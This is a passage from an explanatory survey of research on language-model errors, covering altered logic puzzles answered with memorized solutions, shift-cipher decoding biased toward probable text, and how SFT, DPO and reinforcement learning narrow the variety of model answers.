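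Models did well on the 97 original puzzles but poorly on the trivial versions, often because they reused steps from the harder solution. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also wrote a trivial version with a new setting. In one, supporters of three football clubs replaced the chameleons. Every model did better on the versions with new settings than on the trivial versions that kept the original wording. The football question still reads like a logic puzzle, so a general habit of expecting difficulty should affect it about as much. The improvement suggests that the original wording caused some of the errors, and that the models could handle the simpler logic at least some of the time.

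### Altered logic puzzles

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, altered 25 classic puzzles to make 149 variants with different answers. They tested six commercial and five open models. The leading models solved the originals almost perfectly, but the highest score on the variants was 59.7%, from OpenAI's o3, and the lowest was 22.1%, from Mistral 7B.

In one of the original riddles, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all three go clockwise, so the chance is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 3/4 to the variant. One model's explanation took "randomly pick the clockwise direction" to mean that the ants choose a direction at random. The wording is odd enough that this reading isn't absurd, but it makes the variant the same as the original.

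In another riddle, a condemned man should choose the room of lions that haven't eaten for three years, because the lions must be dead. A variant shortens this to three days. One model still recommended the lions, claiming that they would most likely be dead after three days. It gave the original answer with a false reason for it, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call phantom recall.

They also examined where the reasoning went wrong in 50 solutions from the five open models. They split each step into a premise and a conclusion and checked both. About half of the steps were sound, and between 25% and 35% reached a wrong conclusion. The most common faults in the premises were:

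- too little evidence for the conclusion (24% to 27% of faulty premises)
- assumptions that the puzzle did not support (21% to 23%)
- clues that the model had distorted or made up (18% to 22%)
- mistakes carried over from an earlier step (17% to 20%)

GPT-4o sorted the errors and agreed with human annotators 71% of the time, so small differences between the category counts mean little. The categories also describe faults in logic, not their causes. An unsupported assumption could come from a remembered puzzle or from careless reasoning, so the counts do not show how many errors were due to recall.

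Changing the prompt improved accuracy modestly. The new prompt included instructions to read the problem twice, work through it step by step and check the result. It also included instructions not to use memorized solutions, make assumptions about missing information or apply "standard" interpretations that the puzzle didn't state. Accuracy among the open models rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, with the smallest gain for Llama 3.1 (from 30.9% to 35.6%) and the largest for InternLM (from 26.8% to 36.9%). The most accurate open model, Qwen2.5 7B, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. The prompt combined several changes, so it is unclear which ones mattered. Some of the remaining errors may come from small models that could not solve the variants under any prompt.

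### Familiar solutions in reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length did better on the altered puzzles. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning and scored 29.5%. Of the 51 variants that only one of the two solved, o3 solved 48. The gap was smaller for Google's models (58.4% against 48.3%) and Anthropic's (54.4% against 46.3%). These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models in each pair also differ in other ways. Anthropic's pair, for instance, was Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

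Longer reasoning can also lead a model back to a familiar solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents 84 mathematics problems with an added or changed condition and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle is based on the rabbit-breeding problem that produces the Fibonacci numbers, but states that the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly concluded that the number of rabbits would stay the same. A reasoning model rejected that solution as too trivial, concluded that the infertility must be temporary and went back to the Fibonacci numbers.

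The study also compared two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. On altered problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, QwQ recognized the changed condition more often, in 81.8% of its answers against 75.6%. But when the models recognized the condition, QwQ reached the right answer less often, 49.2% of the time against 59.1%. A second set of problems gave a similar gap, 47.6% against 56.0%. The margins of error are between 6 and 8 points, so these results are only suggestive.

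Jang and colleagues then measured whether each paragraph of a model's reasoning was closer to the solution of the original problem or the altered one. In wrong answers from reasoning models, the share of paragraphs closer to the original grew as the reasoning went on. A few such paragraphs had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply once they made up more than about 40% of the total.

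Familiar solutions may come from post-training as well as pretraining. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses many standard mathematics problems, so it could strengthen a model's use of a standard method from pretraining. The model may then apply that method to a problem where a condition has changed. Testing the base models on the same problems would show how much of this tendency existed before post-training.

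### Decoding a message

Memorized riddles and puzzles can't explain errors on a message that the model has never seen. A *shift cipher* makes it easy to produce such messages. It replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and the reader decodes the message by moving the letters back. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, use FDW as an example, with a shift of 3:

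- F moves back three places to C.
- D moves back three places to A.
- W moves back three places to T.

The message is CAT. The procedure is the same for any text, including nonsense, so how common the answer is shouldn't matter.

Language models decode a message more accurately when the answer is a probable sentence. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, a code people often use online to hide spoilers. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a probable sentence taken from a news site, but 13% when it was an improbable string of words, made by replacing some of a sentence's words and shuffling the order.

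Many of the wrong answers were in fluent English. One message, encoded with a shift of 12, should have been decoded as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The model is unlikely to have memorized this sentence as a solution. It seems to have decoded part of the message and filled in the rest with words that go together.

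McCoy and colleagues explain the drift with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | code) is proportional to P(code | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message. The second is how probable the answer is as text, without considering the coded message. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But if a model understands the cipher imperfectly, it gives several answers some chance of fitting, and the second factor can determine which one it chooses.

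In an example with invented numbers, a coded word correctly decodes to the nonsense word STAZ. The model gives the code a probability of 0.9 if the answer is STAZ and 0.05 if it is STAY, but STAY is 1,000 times as probable as STAZ in ordinary text. The two answers therefore have weights of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which gives STAY a probability of about 98%, even though the code alone favours STAZ by 18 to 1. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model carries out this calculation, only that its errors should follow the same pattern.

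The frequency of the task also matters. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both much better at it, although the two shifts are equally complicated.

### Correct letters, wrong word

The drift toward probable words is easier to see when the model decodes one letter at a time. Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 write out each decoded letter before giving the whole word, and its accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70%, depending on how probable the word was.

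GPT-4 sometimes spelled out a word correctly and then changed it in its final answer. With a shift of 4, it spelled out 21 of 100 nonsense words correctly but changed 14 of them. It spelled out 26 of 100 common words correctly and changed only 7. The same tendency could also correct its mistakes. It reached the right answer after writing at least one wrong letter for 34 common words, but for only one nonsense word.

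The study also gives some evidence that this pull comes from pretraining. Prabhakar and colleagues measured the probability of each word with GPT-2, an old base model from OpenAI. Those probabilities helped predict which words GPT-4 would decode correctly, even after allowing for the size of the shift and how common that shift is online. The researchers did not test GPT-4's base model, so post-training may still have changed the strength of the effect.

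GPT-4 did the same task nearly perfectly when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, so it could do the arithmetic of shifting. A sequence of numbers has no familiar spelling that the model might produce instead of the correct result, although the numbers also made the calculation easier. Prabhakar and colleagues found signs of ordinary calculation errors too, since accuracy generally fell as the shift required more steps.

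Worked examples had much less effect. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o 50 worked examples that together covered every letter of the alphabet. The model barely improved on shifts of 6, 9 and 12 when it had to answer without writing out its work. In Memo Trap, a single example helped larger models, perhaps because they only needed to see which task to do. A cipher also requires carrying out a procedure accurately.

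### Reasoning training and the pull of likely text

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, which made it a natural test of whether post-training could remove this effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of their earlier tests on a preview version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did much better than earlier models on many of them, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

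Task frequency had become less important. When the answers were probable, o1 decoded a shift of 12 about as well as the much more common shift of 13. It did worse on the shift of 12 only when the answers were less probable and the task was harder. Reasoning training seems to have taught the model a procedure that works for uncommon shifts while leaving its performance sensitive to how probable the decoded text is.

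The study proposes two reasons for this. A model that writes out its reasoning is still predicting likely text, so the bias can enter at any step. The model may also compare several lines of reasoning and favour one that ends in a plausible answer. OpenAI did not show users o1's reasoning, so the researchers could not check either explanation.

Later models with visible reasoning provide some support for the second. Musawi and Lu tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on decoding nonsense words. Its reasoning often expressed doubt about its results because they weren't English, and it ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. It got none of the words right, though a higher token limit might have changed that. They could test DeepSeek-R1 on only one nonsense message because its servers were unreliable. Its reasoning expressed the same doubt, but it decoded the message correctly.

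*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested automatically generated instructions for shift ciphers and found that they helped most with less common shifts. They also improved weaker reasoning models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The instructions may help because they explain what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, rare shifts are difficult partly because the models' procedure is incomplete, which instructions can fix.

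In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings and asked which shift had produced them. A random string gives no evidence for one shift over another, but the models had clear preferences, which differed from model to model. The frequency of each shift in web text probably can't fully explain these results, since the developers train on much of the same text.

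None of these newer studies repeats the o1 measurement on a leading model of 2026, so the current size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence up to 2025 suggests that reasoning training weakens models' bias toward likely text but does not remove it. Since this bias matters most when a model is unsure, it should become harder to detect as models get better at a task. A model that makes no mistakes on a cipher may still show the bias on harder problems.

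For ciphers, a simple way to avoid this problem is to have the model write a decoding program and then run it, which produces the correct answer however improbable it looks. When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o for both a program and the decoded text, every program worked, including those for nonsense words, but the text GPT-4o gave was often wrong.

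## Which training stage narrows a model's answers

Many requests have a large number of equally good answers, such as a request for a random number from 0 to 100. But in 2022, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave 97 far more often than most other numbers. Many users and researchers blamed RLHF for this kind of mode collapse. Later work has shown that SFT and DPO can also narrow a model's answers, sometimes severely, and that the effect of each stage varies with its data.

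### How RLHF became the suspect

People who compared OpenAI's models in 2022 noticed that text-davinci-002's answers varied little. When asked for a random number, its most frequent answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, depending on the wording of the request. The older base model davinci's answers were spread much more evenly, with 42 slightly more common than other numbers. When users asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it often replied that the question had no single answer.

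Raising the temperature did not bring back the missing variety. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before other sensible answers appeared. Changing the format worked better, and the model spread its choices fairly evenly when the prompt imitated a Python session about to print a random number. The model could evidently produce other numbers, but ranked them far lower when the request came as a question.

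RLHF was a plausible cause because a reward model scores each answer separately, so a model gets no reward for variety. If one answer scores slightly better than the rest, training favours it every time. Researchers at OpenAI had reportedly seen an extreme case in a model they trained too heavily to write positive text, which ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it began.

But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, not RLHF. FeedME is SFT on highly rated answers, and it also featured in the Resisting Correction results. The observations were still valid, but they were now evidence that SFT can make a model repeat itself.

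A small follow-up test in 2023 compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and with code-davinci-002, probably the base model for both. The RLHF model's choices did not concentrate on 97. On another prompt, the base model's choices were the most concentrated of the three, and across four prompts there was no consistent ranking. However, the test measured only next-token probabilities, and a model can vary its wording a lot while still producing the same content, as probably happened with the wedding stories.

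Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with RLHF more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that this study found RLHF reduced the variety of a model's answers both to a single prompt and across prompts. A survey, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), also lists low *entropy* as a characteristic of RLHF models, meaning that they concentrate probability on a few options.

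Other evidence from the period fits this account less well. For *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts that described writers from different backgrounds, and then used a program to group stories with similar vocabulary. Most of the repetition was in gpt-3.5-turbo, the newest model, which reused names and plots whatever writer the prompt described. Most stories from the other two models formed no clear group, even though OpenAI had trained one of them, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. The other, davinci-instruct-beta, had received only SFT. Hamilton suspects that gpt-3.5-turbo had undergone too much alignment training. But the study included no base model, and gpt-3.5-turbo had also received extra fine-tuning for conversation, so RLHF alone does not explain the difference.

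Karouzos and colleagues cite later studies that attribute the loss of variety to different stages: DPO in storytelling, the reward stage in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning. They argue that none of these studies separated the effect of the training method from that of the data used with it.

### Three training routes from one base model

To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues used OLMo-3, because the Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints saved after each stage of its training. They tested 13 of these checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the others came from three training routes that started from it.

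| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (3 models) | About 2.3 million answers with written reasoning, from two other models | About 200,000 pairs of answers | Verifiable rewards |
| Instruct (3 models) | About 2.2 million answers without written reasoning, from a wider range of sources | About 260,000 pairs of answers | Verifiable rewards |
| RL-Zero (6 models) | None | None | Verifiable rewards, applied directly to the base model |

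Think's examples came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's sources included several GPT models. The two routes are not fully independent, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT.

The researchers gave every checkpoint the same 15 tasks, which covered summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. For the Think models, the researchers removed the written reasoning before comparing answers.

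### Measuring how different the answers are

Counting different words would not reveal whether 16 stories have the same plot. Karouzos and colleagues therefore used a separate model to turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two embeddings can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The *semantic distance* for a prompt is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers:

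D = 1 − (average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers *i* and *j*).

The *Vendi score* turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. The calculation puts the similarities in a table, divides by the number of answers and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is

V = exp(−sum of λ · ln λ).

If answers fall into groups, with identical embeddings inside each group and unrelated embeddings between groups, each nonzero eigenvalue is the share of answers in one group. For example, if a model writes four metaphors for time, three about a river and one about a thief, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a Vendi score of 1.75. Three of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and three have a distance of 1, so the semantic distance is 0.5.

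| Four answers | Semantic distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 |
| Three the same, one unrelated | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Two unrelated pairs | 0.67 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 |

Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so they rarely come close to being unrelated. Even the base version of OLMo-3 had an average semantic distance of only 0.32 and a Vendi score of about 3.4 out of a possible 16.

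### Where OLMo-3 lost its variety

By the end of training, the Think and Instruct models had lost about two-thirds of the base model's semantic distance, but at different stages. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
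| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct compares the model after SFT with the base model, but Instruct's SFT started from a Think model that had only 38% of the original distance left. The additional SFT raised this to 62%, so SFT widened Instruct's answers even though it had narrowed Think's. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources is the likely reason, but they acknowledge that retraining a model whose answers have already narrowed may have its own effects.

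The results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On CRUXEval, which asks what a piece of code does, Instruct lost only 9% of the base model's distance in SFT and then 63% in DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DPO restored 21% and reinforcement learning removed 37%. Someone who tested only CRUXEval could reasonably blame DPO for the narrowing, and someone who tested only GSM8K could blame reinforcement learning, which may help explain why earlier studies disagreed.

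The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but most of them had also changed less in other ways. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Reinforcement learning may have preserved variety partly because it changed the models so little. A version trained for longer on programming was an exception. It solved about two-thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, far more than the base model did. Its semantic distance there was 0.439, slightly above the base model's 0.411. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve accuracy a good deal without making a model's answers more alike overall.

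The kind of reward also affected how much the answers narrowed. The RL-Zero model trained to follow checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's distance on average, while the standard RL-Zero model trained on code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a reward for passing a program's tests leaves fewer acceptable answers than a reward for following a format.

Post-training mostly narrowed the content of the answers, not their vocabulary. On a story-writing task, a measure of the variety of word sequences in the answers rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score, another measure of diversity, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Two stories from Think may therefore share few phrases but still tell much the same story.

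### Turning off the written reasoning

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might itself make their answers similar. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each response with an empty reasoning section, so the models answered directly. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. The researchers report that variety did not recover, and conclude that training had fixed the narrower range of answers in the model's parameters.

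Their measurements support this for most tasks but not for summaries. With reasoning switched off, the final Think model's semantic distance on summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on one set of news summaries and from 0.092 to 0.167 on another. On the other 12 tasks, the average was 0.118 both with and without reasoning.

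The summaries may have become more varied because they became worse. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, preferred the Think model's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it. For one set of news summaries, the rate fell from 98% to 50%. A mixture of good and bad summaries would raise the semantic distance even if the good ones remained very similar. The experiment also measured only final answers, so it does not show whether post-training narrowed the reasoning that leads to them.

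### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer right ones

Losing variety is not always bad, because a model's answers also become more alike when it learns to avoid many different mistakes. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured the semantic distance among all 16 answers and then among the correct ones only. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model.

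| Task | Base, all answers | Instruct, all answers | Base, correct answers | Instruct, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 |

On HumanEval, the distance among all answers fell by 0.318, but among correct answers it fell by only 0.032. About nine-tenths of the apparent loss of variety therefore came from removing wrong programs. On IFEval, where many different answers can satisfy an instruction, the distance fell by 0.195 among all answers and by 0.178 among acceptable ones, so nearly all of the loss came from acceptable answers becoming more alike.

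Karouzos and colleagues estimate that 83% of the loss remains among correct answers for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP they give 38%, although the distances in the table suggest about 62%. The comparison is also imperfect because the base model's correct answers come disproportionately from easier problems, which may allow less variety.

Variety among correct answers is useful for majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. It added only 0.4 points for Think, which was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. An algebra test gives a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 15 points for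 RL-Zero, whose correct answers were about twice as varied, and 7 for Think.

Voting made every model slightly worse on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. When a model's most frequent answer is a misconception, sampling more answers makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

The loss can't be split this way for stories or contested questions, because they have no answer key. GPT-4.1-mini chose the final Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so the change may well benefit readers who want only one story. On PRISM, a set of questions about values and controversial topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic distance. The model may be leaving out some points of view, or it may have stopped wandering off topic. Semantic distance alone can't distinguish between the two.

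### Data, method and the order of training

The OLMo-3 models lost most of their variety without RLHF, so RLHF can't be the only cause of narrower answers. Because their reinforcement stage used verifiable rewards instead of human feedback, the study can't show how RLHF would have affected them. The findings of Kirk and colleagues are still evidence that RLHF can narrow a model's answers, but they don't show that it is the main cause in every model.

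The OLMo-3 results also don't prove that data matters more than method, because Think and Instruct differed in the model from which SFT began as well as in their SFT examples and DPO pairs. The order of the stages matters too, because a stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left. DPO may have had little effect on Think because SFT had already removed so much variety.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each method changes the probabilities of answers. SFT passes on any narrowness in its examples, so if two closely related models wrote all the examples, the trained model will tend to answer as they would. DPO can make many of the less usual answers less likely when a model's answers are still varied, but it has less to change when they are already alike, because the preferred and rejected answers are then alike too. Preference data can also narrow a model's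 answers if raters favour familiar text, a tendency known as typicality bias.

Think and Instruct took different paths but ended with similar variety, at 38% and 34% of the base model's. The researchers infer that data determines when and how sharply the answers narrow, but not how much variety remains at the end. Two paths are weak evidence for this, especially since both shared the same first round of SFT.

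*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that SFT data can cause narrowing. The researchers asked models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's setting, genre, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers measured how varied the labels were. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied stories than smaller post-trained ones, so the gap between base and post-trained models grew with size. Asking for several different stories at once helped but did not close the gap.

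The developers of these models used more than SFT to train them, so the comparison by size does not isolate the effect of any one stage. But Springer and colleagues ran SFT themselves, varying the number of examples and the length of training. A model's stories became less varied as it fitted the examples more closely, and adding examples reduced variety further. This may be why larger models lose more variety, since they can fit the examples more closely.

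Their explanation separates the choice of subject from the writing itself. If *z* stands for the subject and general plan of an answer, then

P(answer | prompt) = sum over *z* of R(z | prompt) × Q(answer | prompt, z).

R is how often the model chooses each subject, and Q is how it writes about a subject once it has chosen one. Suppose 90% of the stories in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data take place in a forest. The developer wants the model to learn Q, the skill of writing a good story on request, but ordinary SFT also teaches it R, so the model begins to set nearly all its stories in forests.

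To keep the two apart, Springer and colleagues pretrained models on documents that began with short labels for topic and other features. The example answers in SFT also began with labels, but SFT trained the model only on the text after them. When answering a prompt, the model first writes labels, drawing on the variety it learned in pretraining, then writes an answer that matches them. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between base and post-trained models on the story test. This is good evidence that ordinary SFT had narrowed the choice of subject, and that a model can learn to follow instructions without losing so much variety.

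The finding that more examples reduce variety differs from the result for OLMo-3, where 2.2 million further examples increased it. The two results could both hold if the effect depends on how varied the examples are compared with the model's current answers. More examples from a narrow source make a model's answers more like that source, while examples from a wider range of sources can broaden answers that have already become narrow.

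### Similar answers from different models

Training data may also explain why models from different companies give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. Most of the requests came from real conversations with chatbots. They measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, where higher numbers mean more similar answers. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

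Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues mention pretraining data, alignment, memorization and training on text from other models as possible causes, but leave the question open. They didn't compare base and post-trained models, so their results can't show which stage made the answers similar.

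The size of the effect is also disputed. Jiang and colleagues used answers to different requests as a reference point. These had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, though the researchers note that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a topic and a format. They therefore measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request.

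These pairs already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the share, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Shared topics and formats therefore explain part of the similarity but not all of it.

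This criticism matters less for the OLMo-3 study, which compared models on the same prompts. A shared topic makes every checkpoint's answers more alike, so it can't by itself explain why the answers became more similar after training. But because of this effect, a semantic distance of 0.12 is hard to interpret without comparing it to the base model's 0.32.

The two groups also disagree about the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models by the comparison each one made. A river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in 3%, and there were many other rare comparisons. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, a river appeared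 in 81%. This suggests that the models share one strong default metaphor rather than two. The rarer comparisons show that the models can still give other answers, and rewording the prompt made the answers more varied on most of the researchers' measures.

Pretraining alone could have made the river the models' default metaphor for time, because people have long compared time to a river. If most human writers would give the same answer, the models may just be reproducing a frequent pattern from pretraining. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to a few of the prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline. Giving the corresponding base models the same prompt would help show whether they already had this default.

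## The repeated coffee joke and raters' taste for the typical

A user who asks a post-trained model for a coffee joke in five separate conversations may get the same joke each time. In the example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the coffee files a police report because "it got mugged". The model can tell other coffee jokes if the request is worded differently.

Zhang and colleagues trace the repetition to the people who rate answers for preference optimization. They argue that when two answers are equally good, raters tend to choose the more familiar one, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. The idea comes from psychology, where experiments have found that people grow to like what they encounter often and judge text truer and better when it is easy to process. When many jokes are equally good, even a mild preference for the familiar could decide which one the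 model learns to tell.

### From the raters' preference to the model's answers

Zhang and colleagues write the score of answer *y* to prompt *x* as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model, taken here to be the base model, gives that answer. This probability measures how typical the answer is. The number α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε(x) is noise that affects all answers to the same prompt equally. Raters prefer the first of two answers with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Rana's formula for broken bans.

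Training then looks for the model π that maximizes

(average of r over answers from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the model's own answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

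where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows why no other model does better. For any π, the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part is the same for every model, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*.

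The last step is to put the raters' score into this solution. The typicality term becomes exp(α · log π_ref / β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the π_ref already in the formula gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The noise cancels out because it multiplies the probability of every answer to the prompt by the same factor. Without typicality bias, α is 0 and γ is 1, so equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. With any positive α, γ exceeds 1, and the common answers become more likely relative to the rare ones. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

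### Five equally good jokes

Suppose the base model generates five equally good coffee jokes with probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The factor exp(r_true/β) is the same for all five, so their new relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ. For γ = 3, the first joke's weight is 0.3³ = 0.027. The five weights add up to 0.055, so the first joke's new probability is 0.027 / 0.055, or about 49%.

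| Joke | Base model | γ = 3 | γ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 49% | 74% |
| Second | 25% | 28% | 21% |
| Third | 20% | 15% | 4% |
| Fourth | 15% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Fifth | 10% | 2% | 0.03% |

These values of γ are illustrative. For the first, α is twice β, and for the second, α is six times β.

Even γ = 7 would not usually produce the same joke five times running. The chance of five identical jokes is about 0.4% in the base model, 3% with γ = 3 and 23% with γ = 7. γ would have to be about 21 to reach 90%, unless the base model favoured one joke more strongly than in this example. Typicality bias can therefore turn a small lead into a large one, but it can explain a model that almost never varies its joke only if the bias is very strong relative to β or there is some other cause as well.

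### Evidence from helpfulness ratings

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and estimated how well the difference between the two answers predicted which was rated more helpful.

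The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer in its pair had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the better rating. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

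This shows that raters found the more typical of two equally correct answers more helpful on average, but not that they preferred it *because* it was typical. One of two equally correct answers can still be clearer, better organized or more complete, and a base model may also assign a higher probability to writing with these qualities. The ratings also measure helpfulness, so they can't show how strongly people favour a familiar joke over a fresh one. A more direct test would train one model on ordinary preference data and another on data with the bias removed, then compare how often each repeats itself.

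The estimated α also applies to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If every joke were 20 tokens long, an α of 0.57 per token would be about 0.03 for the whole joke. That gives γ ≈ 1.3 when β is 0.1, which would hardly change the probabilities of the five jokes, and γ ≈ 3.9 when β is 0.01. The HelpSteer estimates are therefore of little use for determining the size of γ unless β is known.

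A second check used five base models and four preference datasets, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The effect is small, and the pairs were not matched for correctness, so some of it probably reflects better answers being more probable. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset, so if typicality bias is behind these results, it may affect language-model judges as well as human ones.

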